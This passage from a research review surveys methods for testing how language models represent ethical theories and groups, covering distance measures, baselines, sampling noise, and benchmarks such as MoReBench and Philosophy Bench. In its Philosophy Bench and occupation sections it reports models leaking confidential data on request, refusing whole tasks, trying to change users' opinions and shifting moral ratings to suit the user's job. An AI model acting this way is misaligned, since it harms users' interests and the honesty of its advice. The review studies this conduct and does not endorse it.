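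These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used the same three sets of questions to test six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With personas alone, the percentages the models stated had an average error of 0.288. The 2024 averages include the easier version with five examples, so this result doesn't show that models have got worse. It doesn't suggest great progress either, at least among models weaker than today's strongest.

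Liu and colleagues also found that the percentages a model states often don't match the answers it gives. When three of the models predicted the opinions of particular countries, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's most likely answer on 37% of the questions. So a model might correctly state that 70% of utilitarians would break the promise, but say "keep it" whenever someone asks it to answer as a utilitarian. To summarize the model more fairly, they took a weighted average of the stated percentages and the token probabilities, though this doesn't improve the model's answers. The combined estimate's top answer matched the model's own 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6%, but its mean error rose from 0.288 to 0.338.

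Researchers who want a forecast can use the percentages a model states, but to learn what the model tells users, they need its answers from many ordinary conversations. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) treated each conversation as one respondent. He recommends letting the model reason before it answers and running at least 100 conversations, whereas most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten.

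Free-form replies need to be grouped by meaning, because "keep your word" and "help him as you agreed" are the same verdict. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a method for one-word answers that generates 100 words per question and groups those with similar meanings, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". Moral advice would be harder to group, since a reply's advice on whether to drive may depend on whether the neighbour can find someone else.

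### Choosing a distance measure

For a yes-or-no question, total variation is the difference between the predicted and actual approval rates, so a model that predicts 95% approval when the actual figure is 70% has an error of 0.25. It also suits questions with several unordered options, such as "help the neighbour", "drive" and "ask someone else to drive". It is easy to interpret because it equals the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the actual ones.

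Jensen-Shannon divergence is also for unordered options. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y))

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. It is useful when researchers are worried that a model leaves out a minority view. Suppose people's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%. One model gives 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Both have a total variation of 0.1, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.057 for the model that drops the last answer and 0.010 for the other. KL divergence, calculated directly from the people's answers to the first model's, would be infinite because of the zero. However, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.057 has no everyday meaning, and Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting missing answers separately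 whichever measure a study uses.

Neither measure takes account of the order of the options, which matters when people rate how wrong an act is. Wasserstein distance does. For N options one step apart, it is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. Suppose everyone in a group rates breaking the promise 1 on a scale from 1, not wrong, to 5, extremely wrong. One model puts 20% of its answers at 2 and the rest at 1, and another puts 20% at 5 and the rest at 1. Total variation is 0.2 for both. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for the near miss and 0.8 for the other, because that 20% is four steps away. Dividing by N − 1 puts scales of different lengths on the same footing. The measure assumes that all steps are equal, which people's use of words like "slightly" and "extremely" may not bear out.

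The choice of metric can change which model looks best. Libovický compared KL divergence with the squared difference between average answers, and the two correlated only moderately (0.47) across the four small models he tested.

### A worked example

Even a well-chosen distance measure can mislead if researchers average it over the wrong people. Suppose utilitarians are 20% of a population, deontologists 30% and pluralists 50%, and a survey finds the approval rates shown here for breaking the promise. Two models predict these rates.

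| | Real people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians who approve | 70% | 46.5% | 95% |
| Deontologists who approve | 25% | 46.5% | 5% |
| Pluralists who approve | 50% | 46.5% | 50% |
| Everyone who approves | 46.5% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Mean group error | – | 0.162 | 0.150 |
| Largest group error | – | 0.235 | 0.250 |
| Gap between utilitarians and deontologists | 45 points | 0 points | 90 points |
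| Chance that two utilitarians disagree | 42% | 50% | about 10% |

Model A matches the whole population exactly, but it gives the same figure for every group, so it has learned nothing about ethical views. Model B is slightly off for the population but has the lower mean group error. By that measure it is better, although it doubles the real gap between utilitarians and deontologists, and its largest group error is worse than Model A's.

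Model B has two faults that researchers should distinguish. Exaggeration means making the differences between groups larger than they really are. Flattening means giving members of one group more similar answers than real members give, as when Model B's utilitarians almost never disagree. With only two options, a group's approval rate fixes how much its members disagree, so the faults tend to occur together. On a rating scale, a model can match a group's average and still flatten the group, because the average is the same whether half the people answer 1 and half answer 7 or everybody answers 4. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on personality surveys and economic games. General-purpose models tended to understate how much people's responses varied, even though they predicted the average better than models trained specially on behavioural data.

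The example also shows why it isn't enough to check that a description moves the answer in the right direction. Wu and Bodhwani propose subtracting the error with the description from the error without it, so a positive result means the description helped. Suppose Model B says 46.5% without a description. Telling it that the people are deontologists reduces its error from 0.215 to 0.200, a gain of 0.015, although the new answer is well past the true figure. Telling it that they are utilitarians also moves the answer in the right direction, but so far past the true figure that the error rises from 0.235 to 0.250.

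Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, designed a score for the gaps between groups. They calculate the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average of all the countries, once for the model and once for humans, then divide the model's figure by the human one. A score of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. If we treat the three ethical groups as countries, Model A scores 0% and Model B about 520%. Model B only doubles the main gap, but divergence grows much faster than the gap, so the score doesn't show how many times larger the model's gap is.

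To see how much ordinary measures miss, Chae and colleagues took real survey answers and erased every difference between countries. This produced an error only 9.3% as large as a language model's typical error on a survey of social values, and 2.3% as large on a personality test, so the loss of every national difference could easily be overlooked. In their tests of four models, prompts with detailed made-up biographies usually came closest to the human answers country by country, but preserved only 14% to 59% of the differences between countries. Prompts that named only the country exaggerated those differences to 184% to 501% of their real size. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies may have done badly because their traits had nothing to do with the country. They use "flattening" to mean narrowed differences between countries, which is a separate problem from too little variety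 within one country.

Their score can also miss large errors, as an invented case from Wu and Bodhwani shows. Two groups of equal size approve of something at rates of 80% and 20%, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The population figure is right and the score for gaps would be 100%, yet the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A test therefore has to report the match for the whole population, the error for each group, the size and direction of the gaps between groups, and the spread of answers within each group.

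### Correlations across questions

All of these can be right on every question while the model is wrong about how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a group approves of breaking a promise to do more good, and half approves of lying to do more good. Among 100 real members, 30 approve of both acts, 30 of neither and 40 of just one. A model simulates 100 members, of whom 45 approve of both, 45 of neither and 10 of just one. It matches the 50% approval rate on each question, but its simulated people are far more consistent than the real ones, with a correlation between the two answers of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

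Libovický developed the self-correlation distance to detect this. He computes the correlation between every pair of questions, once across human respondents and once across separate runs of the model, and puts each set of correlations in a table. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In the example, the human and model correlations differ by 0.6, and the pair of questions appears twice in each table, so the distance is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85.

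With 143 questions from an international values survey, the self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the populations of different countries, and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. One version of the Mistral model matched Americans' average answers about as well as one Western country matches another, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. All four models were small and are now old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Most people with some utilitarian leanings don't apply the theory to everything, as the Oxford scale's two parts show. Because it is easy to imagine a utilitarian who does, the measure is especially useful for ethical views.

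### Baselines

A model's error needs to be compared with that of a simple guess. In the worked example, guessing 50% for every group gives errors of 0.20, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.150. Model B does no better, despite its apparent knowledge of ethics, and Model A does worse. Model A's population average is also a useful baseline, because a model that can't beat it has gained nothing from being told about the groups.

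Giving every answer option equal probability scores well for any group that is evenly divided. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated answers matched theirs, and Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. A good score for pluralists might have the same explanation, so researchers should compare each group's score with the score that equal probabilities would get for that group.

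People's guesses are another baseline. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the opinions of American groups. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same sets of questions. The researchers didn't find this encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other political party thinks.

If the model sees some of a person's earlier answers, a method that only compares wording may predict the rest nearly as well as the model does. Someone who agrees that lying is wrong will probably agree that deceiving people is wrong, and predicting this takes no grasp of her ethics. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tested such a method on two surveys about vehicles. The method chose the new answer closest in meaning to one the person had already given. Three recent language models always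 beat it on a survey about self-driving cars. On a survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than this method when they saw only 20% of a person's answers. Only the first survey's data were public, so the models may have done better on that survey because they had seen it, or something like it, in training. The same comparison is worth making for any model that infers a person's ethical view from her earlier verdicts.

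### Sampling noise in small groups

The survey's figures are uncertain too. If the true approval rate in a group is p and the survey reaches n of its members, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Kahane and colleagues labelled 50 people utilitarians. If the true rate among such people is 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and 95% of samples of this size would show approval between about 57% and 83%. Even a model that stated exactly 70% would appear to be wrong by about 5 points on average. With samples this small, the difference of 0.012 between the mean group errors of Models A and B would not show that either model is better.

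Sampling the model's answers also adds noise. With 100 conversations, the minimum Libovický recommends, a share of 70% on a single question still has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

Using more dilemmas helps, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample of people. If the 50 utilitarians happen to be unusually strict about promises, they will be strict in every dilemma about promises. Chae and colleagues account for this uncertainty by drawing respondents at random from their sample, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculating the result. They repeat this 2,000 times to see how much the result varies. Reducing this error requires more people. Estimating a 70% approval rate to within 5 points takes about 320 utilitarians, which means surveying about 1,800 members of the public if utilitarians are as common as Kahane and colleagues found.

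## Experiments that tell the model which ethical theory to use

Researchers can test whether a model applies utilitarianism correctly by giving it a dilemma, telling it to use that theory, and comparing its answer with what the theory implies. They don't need to survey utilitarians, and the same method works for other theories. In the fullest version of this design, the model gets the same dilemma several times: with no theory, with only the theory's name, and with the name and a definition. The researchers then compare the verdicts, the reasons or both.

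Suppose the model's default advice to the woman who promised to help her neighbour move is to keep her word. If it gives the same advice when told to reason as a Kantian, it may have applied Kant's ethics or ignored the instruction. Telling it to reason as a utilitarian is a better test here, because the model has to change its answer to follow that instruction. The share of verdicts that change is therefore a poor score by itself, because a model whose default already fits a theory will look hard to steer towards it.

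A model that passes such a test can apply the theory, but it may still be bad at predicting what share of utilitarians would approve of an action. The test also doesn't show how the model answers someone who mentions being a utilitarian but doesn't tell it to use the theory.

### Dilemmas on which the theories disagree

Telling a model to use a different theory should change its verdict only if the theories disagree about the case. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 657 ambiguous dilemmas. They had a language model answer each one from five perspectives: utilitarianism, Kant's deontology, Aristotle's virtue ethics, care ethics (which prioritizes responsibility within relationships) and contractualism (which forbids acts that break principles nobody could reasonably reject).

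Each dilemma came in two versions, with opposite outcomes if the person deciding did nothing. In one example, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting to be told, and the person must decide whether to tell him to kill it. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the person must decide whether to stop him. Anyone who favours a quick death should answer yes to the first and no to the second. A model that answers no both times has favoured doing nothing, whatever happens to the deer, which Lee and colleagues call omission bias.

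The woman's case could also have two versions. In one, she will help her neighbour unless she tells the food bank that she can drive. In the other, a friend has already put her on the food bank's rota, and she will drive unless she takes her name off. If driving does more good, a utilitarian should say yes to telling the food bank she can drive and no to leaving the rota, while a strict Kantian should give the opposite answers.

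At least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes in only 218 of the 657 dilemmas, about a third. This figure depends on how well one model played five philosophers, and Lee and colleagues don't treat the panel's verdicts as correct. Still, it suggests that a set of dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity can include many on which naming a theory makes little difference.

Lee and colleagues then gave the 218 dilemmas to eight other models without mentioning any theory. On average, the models chose to do nothing in both versions about 30% of the time, compared with 12% for a random sample of the excluded dilemmas. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. This complicates any claim about a model's default ethics, because a model that merely tends to choose inaction will look like a deontologist if the rule-keeping option in a test is usually to decline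 to act.

### Grading the reasons

Two theories can recommend the same act for different reasons, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model used the right theory. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) grade the reasoning instead. Their main set has 1,000 dilemmas with grading criteria that favour no theory. A separate set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. In Gauthier's theory, the moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would accept in a fair bargain.

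The MoReBench prompt names the theory and defines it in a paragraph, so it mainly tests whether a model can apply a definition it is given. It defines utilitarianism as making whichever decision has the best consequences. A model that reasoned like Brad Hooker, who looks instead for the rules with the best consequences, would presumably lose marks. Researchers have since used the definitions to build vectors that steer a model's internal activity.

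Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, to write the criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviews each list. For the woman's case, a utilitarian list might give +3 for comparing the food bank's gain with the neighbour's loss, +2 for counting the damage to trust, and −3 for treating the promise as binding regardless of its effects. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the opposite scores 0. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, checks which criteria each response meets.

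The 14 models averaged 65.9 on Kantian deontology and 64.8 on utilitarianism, significantly better than on virtue ethics (58.0) or contractarianism (56.7). Scores varied much more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. The range was narrowest on contractualism, where the same two models were still 31 points apart.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on Kantian ethics and utilitarianism because academic writing covers these theories thoroughly, or because of how companies train models on people's preferences. But some theories may have had easier tests, since each had its own 30 dilemmas and its own criteria. It is probably easier to check whether a response counts the people affected than whether it shows the practical wisdom of a virtuous person. Using the same dilemmas for all five theories would remove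 part of this problem, though the criteria would still differ.

The scores also depend on what the grader was given. Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the models' thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Companies with closed models tend to release only a summary of this reasoning, and a consideration missing from the summary earns no marks. That may have lowered Gemini's scores, though GPT-5's traces were also summaries and scored much better on the main set. The grading model also made mistakes. Measured against human experts, its F1 score, where 100 is perfect, was about 76 in its worst category.

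On the main set of dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues found that moral reasoning scores correlated only weakly with user preference ratings and with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding (all between −0.25 and 0.22). Because these dilemmas were theory-neutral, the correlations don't show whether a model that is good at mathematics would apply Kant's theory well. They are also imprecise because they come from only 14 models, and a true correlation of 0.6 could easily produce a result of 0.2. The largest model in a family usually didn't score highest, partly because smaller models wrote longer traces that met more criteria. When Chiu and colleagues corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

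### Default leanings in Philosophy Bench

Benedict Brady and Matt Mandel's *Philosophy Bench* (2026) tests how models act as agents carrying out a job with simulated tools, such as a customer database or a warehouse system. In each of 100 scenarios, the act with the best outcome breaks a rule. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes two of them. In one, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In the other, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study.

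For each scenario, Brady and Mandel describe three to five possible responses. A consequentialist response, which gets the best outcome by breaking the rule, scores +1. A deontological response scores −1, and a compromise that both sides could endorse scores 0. Refusals, evasions and incompetent attempts count as "botched" and receive no score. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide by majority vote which response the tested model gave, without seeing the scores. The tested model's lean is its average score over all scenarios.

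According to The Decoder, Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of user requests that would violate a deontological principle. Claude differed most from other models on honesty, where it would refuse a whole task rather than break a norm. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused. The GPT-5 models had the lowest rate of outright mistakes, 12.8%, but mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly for how easily instructions changed its ethical leaning.

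Grok's score may reflect obedience rather than consequentialism. In both of The Decoder's examples, the user asks for the rule to be broken, so an agent that does whatever users ask will score +1 without considering any consequences. The Decoder also says that Grok reflected little on the moral side of its tasks. A few scenarios in which the user insists on the rule, but the best outcome requires defying the user, would distinguish the two explanations. Claude's score is also ambiguous, since refusing to share data may reflect a duty, general caution or an accurate forecast that leaks do more harm than good.

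Brady and Mandel have published detailed results only for Opus 4.7. Most of the models in the comparison now have successors, which may have different leanings.

### Why deontological instructions had more effect

Brady and Mandel also ran the scenarios with a consequentialist or a deontological instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most, and it also refused more often under either instruction. The Decoder reports that, across model families, deontological instructions made the models' answers much more sceptical of arguments from good outcomes, while consequentialist instructions had a weaker effect in the other direction. The Decoder does not explain this difference, which could have several causes.

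In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling and colleagues (2024) measured how far prompts could shift a model's behaviour from its baseline. They found that steering was limited partly because the baseline was already skewed, and partly because models moved more easily in one direction than the other.

These are different limits, and comparing only the sizes of the shifts doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a model starts at −0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1. A deontological instruction moves it to −0.9 and a consequentialist one moves it to +0.2. The second shift is larger, 0.8 against 0.3, but it covers only 50% of the distance available in its direction, while the first covers 75%. A skewed baseline could explain why a deontological instruction has a large effect on Grok, which starts far from the deontological end. It would predict a small effect on Claude,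 which starts near that end.

Another explanation is that companies train models not to leak data or evade safety rules. A deontological instruction reinforces the caution that this training encourages, while a consequentialist one requires the model to overcome it. If so, the asymmetry should shrink in scenarios about rules that nobody trains models to protect, such as keeping a promise to a neighbour.

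Refusals could also produce some of the effect. Suppose a model gives 40 consequentialist responses, 40 deontological ones and 20 compromises, for an average of 0. After an instruction, 20 of the consequentialist responses become refusals and the other responses stay the same. The average of the remaining 80 is (20 − 40)/80, or −0.25. The model now looks more deontological, although it gave no more deontological responses than before. Brady and Mandel also report a second score, which multiplies the average by the share of scenarios that got a usable response. This is equivalent to counting each refusal as 0. Here it gives −0.20, so it removes only a little of the distortion.

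The weaker effect might reflect good reasoning. "Don't break the rule" is easy to follow, but a consequentialist has to predict what will happen. An agent that thinks carefully about leaking customer data may expect lawsuits and lost trust, and so keep the rule for consequentialist reasons. Brady and Mandel would score that choice as deontological. Scenarios that rule out such side effects would show whether the agent had ignored its instruction or applied it well.

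### Placebo instructions

Even irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's answers, so an experiment needs something like a placebo. *Encoding Values* (Balaji, Nema and colleagues, 2025) tested seven "constitutions" of similar length, each with ten principles. Five expressed real moral outlooks: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, Indigenous sovereignty, universal human rights and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity. One was neutral, and the last was a placebo built from random adjectives. Four models answered 100 questions under each constitution, for a total of 2,800 answers.

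The real constitutions consistently brought the answers closer to the intended outlook and raised the quality scores another language model gave them. The placebo didn't, so the content of the principles made a difference beyond the presence of a long list. Toxicity stayed the same, and the effects were strongest on morally charged tasks.

It's less clear that the verdicts changed. The measures Balaji and colleagues used included how similar an answer was in meaning to texts associated with an outlook, and what share of its words were characteristic of that outlook. A model could improve on both by mentioning ancestors and the land more often while still giving the woman the same advice about Saturday. Also, none of the seven constitutions was a classical ethical theory. It would be useful to add a test that gives a model the definition of utilitarianism under the heading "deontology". If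 the model still tells the woman to keep her promise, it has relied on what it associates with the name.

In *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) evaluated 46 models for the Christian organisation ÉVANGILE21 and found that scores on ethics changed significantly when the question included a phrase as short as "according to Christianity" or "in Christianity". Asking about a religion's teaching in this way is closer to asking for a theory than to asking what churchgoers think. But Christians disagree about that teaching more than utilitarians disagree about whether well-being matters, so a score for faithfulness depends on whose Christianity the researchers use. Graham and Noble also regard pluralism as an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology or ethics, though they think a principled form of it could be a significant improvement.

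Some researchers instead use ethical theories to make models more accurate. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that lead a model through explicit values and ethical theories before it answers, and found that these improved its accuracy and coherence. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the model applied a theory faithfully. If a care-ethics prompt produces more answers that match the reference labels, the labelers may just have had views close to care ethics. A model that applied utilitarianism faithfully would be marked wrong wherever the labelers' judgments differed from utilitarian ones.

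### Effects on political answers

An instruction about ethics can also change answers to questions that don't mention ethics. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 12 models endorse or reject a moral view and then take the Political Compass Test. The test uses responses to 62 political statements to place people on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

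Yuan and colleagues expressed the moral view in four ways. In the first, they told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected the view. In the second, they presented a set of answers to moral questions as the model's own. In the third, they attributed the same answers to another person, whose political opinions the model had to predict. In the fourth, the model played a political strategist choosing the option most likely to appeal to a voter with those answers. The figures here show the average difference between endorsing and rejecting utilitarianism.

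| How the model learned the moral view | Shift to the economic right | Shift to the authoritarian side | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the view | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Answers presented as its own | 2.35 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| Another person's answers | 2.81 | 2.82 | 0.70 |
| A voter's answers | 3.50 | 4.60 | 0.93 |

The last column gives the length of the average of the 12 models' shifts, with each shift treated as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 if all the models move in the same direction and 0 if their movements cancel out. The name of utilitarianism alone moved the models an average of 3.31 points, nearly as far as the 3.67 points for answers presented as their own. But the name moved them in very different directions, while the concrete judgments in the answers moved most of them the same way. The models evidently associated different politics with the word "utilitarian".

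Deontology had a less consistent effect. With answers presented as the model's own, the average shift was 1.49 points to the left and 0.68 towards the libertarian side, and agreement on direction was only 0.36. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deontology leaves models more room for interpretation because it has many rules and no single quantity to maximize. Some of the broader moral concerns in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire made a much larger difference. Endorsing care for others instead of rejecting it moved models 5.76 points to the left.

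Yuan and colleagues connect the utilitarian shift with a common reading of the theory, in which pursuing total welfare supports efficient markets and central regulation. However, utilitarianism does not require authoritarian politics, and John Stuart Mill, one of its most famous defenders, wrote *On Liberty*. The materials may partly explain the result. The utilitarian answers concerned six dilemmas based on historical events, and if most of these dilemmas involved harming some people for a greater good, the answers would reflect only one half of the Oxford scale. A prompt based on the other half, which concerns helping distant strangers, might well move models to the left.

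The shifts also compare endorsing utilitarianism with rejecting it, so they don't show how utilitarians differ from Kantians or any other particular group. Without a survey of real utilitarians' politics, we can't tell whether the largest shift, in the strategist's version, is exaggerated. Either way, the side effect is worrying in a chatbot, because a user who asks for a utilitarian answer about her promise hasn't asked for a different view of taxes later in the conversation.

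### The pluralist as a target

A model's answers are harder to grade when it is told to use Ross's pluralism than when it is told to use utilitarianism or strict deontology, because either answer can fit Ross's view when the stakes are moderate. A grader would have to pick one answer arbitrarily or accept both and let any model pass.

Researchers can get around this by varying the stakes and looking at how the model's answers change. Suppose keeping the promise produces 1,000 units of good, counting every side effect.

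| Good produced by driving | Utilitarian | Strict deontologist | Pluralist like Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 units | Drive | Help the neighbour | Help the neighbour |
| 1,300 units | Drive | Help the neighbour | Either |
| 100,000 units | Drive | Help the neighbour | Drive |

The pluralist agrees with the deontologist at 1,001 units and with the utilitarian at 100,000, so only the change from one answer to the other distinguishes her from both. A researcher doesn't need to know exactly where the change should come, only that it should happen once. A model that says "drive" at 1,300 units and "help the neighbour" at 2,000 isn't weighing the competing considerations. Researchers can also detect a model that imitates pluralism by answering as a utilitarian half the time and as a deontologist the other half, because its answers would be split evenly at every level, including those where Ross's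 answer is clear.

The model's reasons also provide evidence. A pluralist who tells the woman to drive should still give the promise some weight and be able to say why the food bank's need outweighed it in this case. A model could learn to recite such reasons, so the test should also include its verdicts.

Existing benchmarks mostly leave out pluralists. None of the five theories in MoReBench-Theory is pluralist, and Lee and colleagues' panel has no pluralist. In Philosophy Bench, an average of 0 doesn't show that a model is pluralist, because it can get that score by choosing the compromise every time. A pluralist would more likely break the rule in some scenarios and keep it in others. If she did each half the time, her average would also be 0, but her standard deviation would be 1 instead of 0. Brady and Mandel also calculate the standard deviation, so their data could distinguish a pluralist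 from a model that always compromises, although a model that answered at random would also have a high standard deviation.

The main set of MoReBench comes closer to what a pluralist test needs. Its criteria don't assume a theory, and responses earn credit for identifying the considerations in a case and explaining how they weigh against each other. To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. Models were worst at weighing considerations. On average, their reasoning traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about integrating the different considerations. In the example that Chiu and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning went no further than a statement that it should provide a balanced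 analysis. A pluralist also has to weigh the duties on each side, which is harder than listing them.

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each case with three numbers rather than a single label. The numbers add up to 1 and represent the influence of consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. Someone might withhold information, for example, to reduce harm, to follow an institution's rules or to protect a vulnerable person. Aijaz and colleagues collected 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories, including Ross's. Their system classified cases with 88.89% accuracy.

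This system sorts descriptions of cases and is not told to reason as a pluralist. Aijaz and colleagues also use "pluralism" to mean a mixture of theories, whereas Ross had one theory with several duties. A result such as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 indicates which theories fit the case, but not whether the woman should drive. The accuracy figure may also overstate how well the system works. When the researchers couldn't find enough real cases for a theory, they had a language model write more from a description of the theory, and such cases may be unusually easy to recognise.

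Chatbots might also be pluralist about disagreement without being instructed to be. In *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026), researchers at the University of Haifa compared four chatbots with 335 people using the Magic Wand Survey, a set of conflicts between values. They measured whether respondents saw merit in both sides ("cognitive pluralism") and whether they were willing to let the disagreement continue ("behavioural pluralism").

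The chatbots were better than people at seeing both sides. Overall, they were about as willing as people to preserve differences, but they were less willing on some charged issues, such as capital punishment. Israel National News reports that they often took opportunities to change other people's opinions to match their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic and ChatGPT 4o the least, though both models are now old.

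This kind of tolerance doesn't make a chatbot a moral pluralist, since Mill wanted people to go on disagreeing and he was a utilitarian. A chatbot's score on the Magic Wand Survey is weak evidence of whether it could weigh a promise to a neighbour against a food bank's need for a driver.

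## Experiments that change only what the model knows about the asker

Some experiments change only what the model knows about the asker, such as her job. Nobody tells the model to adopt a persona or apply a theory, so if its verdict changes, it has adapted without being asked. People seeking moral advice rarely tell a chatbot to play a judge. More often, they have mentioned their job in the same conversation or an earlier one. These experiments therefore come closest to showing whether models make conditional moral judgments in ordinary use. However, most of the researchers were looking for sycophancy, and few compared the models' shifts with what real people think.

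### The asker's occupation

Fourie and colleagues gave their simulated users 20 occupations. Ten were conventional, such as judge, physician, teacher and police officer. The other ten included debt collector, lobbyist, casino pit boss and payday lender. Each user discussed work in neutral terms and then asked the model how wrong an act seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. The opening messages had nearly the same length and structure for every occupation.

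The acts came from ten moral rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert thought people everywhere implicitly share. Five forbid harming people directly, by killing them, causing them pain, disabling them, or depriving them of freedom or pleasure. The others forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. Fourie and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, neither of which reasoned before answering. They ran 30 conversations with each model for every combination of occupation and act, or 6,000 per model. Each conversation covered only one act, so the model couldn't adjust its rating to fit earlier ones.

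The user's occupation made a statistically significant difference to both models' ratings of all ten acts. Average ratings for breaking the law differed by up to 36.2 points between occupations in GPT-4.1-mini and up to 21.7 points in Gemini. For depriving someone of pleasure, the largest difference in GPT-4.1-mini was slightly wider, at 36.8 points. Gemini's ratings of killing could vary little because they averaged 99.5 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing for some users, including judges, debt collectors and repossession agents.

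These ranges compare the two most extreme of 20 occupations, so they overstate the effect of a typical change of occupation. If the 20 averages roughly follow a normal distribution, two occupations picked at random differ by about 11 points when the range is 36.2 points, and by about 7 when it is 21.7.

Fourie and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in each act's ratings came from differences between occupations rather than between repeated conversations that used the same occupation.

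| Act | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | 61% | 73% |
| Breaking the law | 31% | 62% |
| Depriving someone of pleasure | 34% | 54% |
| Breaking a promise | 46% | 43% |
| Causing pain | 35% | 20% |
| Killing | 11% | 37% |

With 20 occupations and 600 ratings, occupation would account for about 3% of the variance by chance alone. A large share of the variance can still reflect a small shift in ratings. Occupation accounted for 11% of the variance in Gemini's ratings of killing, but the standard deviation of those ratings was only 0.45 points, so the shift was a small fraction of a point.

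The ratings often shift in a direction that fits the user's job. GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss, and both models were fairly lenient about law-breaking when the user was a community organiser. The results for judges are puzzling, because GPT-4.1-mini put breaking the law near the top of the scale while Gemini rated it much lower and less consistently. Gemini also refused to answer relatively often when the user was a judge, so its average there is less reliable.

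Fourie and colleagues tried to create a baseline in which the models attributed no profession to the user, but the models did so even after a generic conversation. The researchers could therefore compare each occupation only with the average of all 20. If the conversations for all 20 occupations made the models stricter than they would be with a stranger, the results wouldn't show it.

### Whether the occupational shifts are appropriate

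No human judges or debt collectors took part, so nobody knows whether real ones differ in the same way. A survey could show this, but even if they did, that wouldn't be enough to justify the shifts in the model's answers, because the user asked how wrong the act seemed to the model, not what people in her profession think. Gert also meant his rules to bind every rational person regardless of status, so on his view a debt collector and a community organiser should get the same answer.

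Fourie and colleagues are more open to differences. They expect moral answers to differ between, say, soldiers in combat and doctors caring for terminally ill patients, and want researchers to decide how much difference is acceptable. Jobs can create special duties, but the question in their experiment didn't say who was breaking the law.

A more charitable explanation is that the models were judging different acts. "Breaking the law" might suggest an unauthorised march when the user is a community organiser and the illegal seizure of a car when she repossesses vehicles. A model could reasonably rate the march as less serious, though it should say which act it is judging. Researchers could check this explanation by asking about a specific act, such as parking without paying. If the differences between occupations disappeared, the models had probably been filling in missing details.

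### Personal profiles and blame

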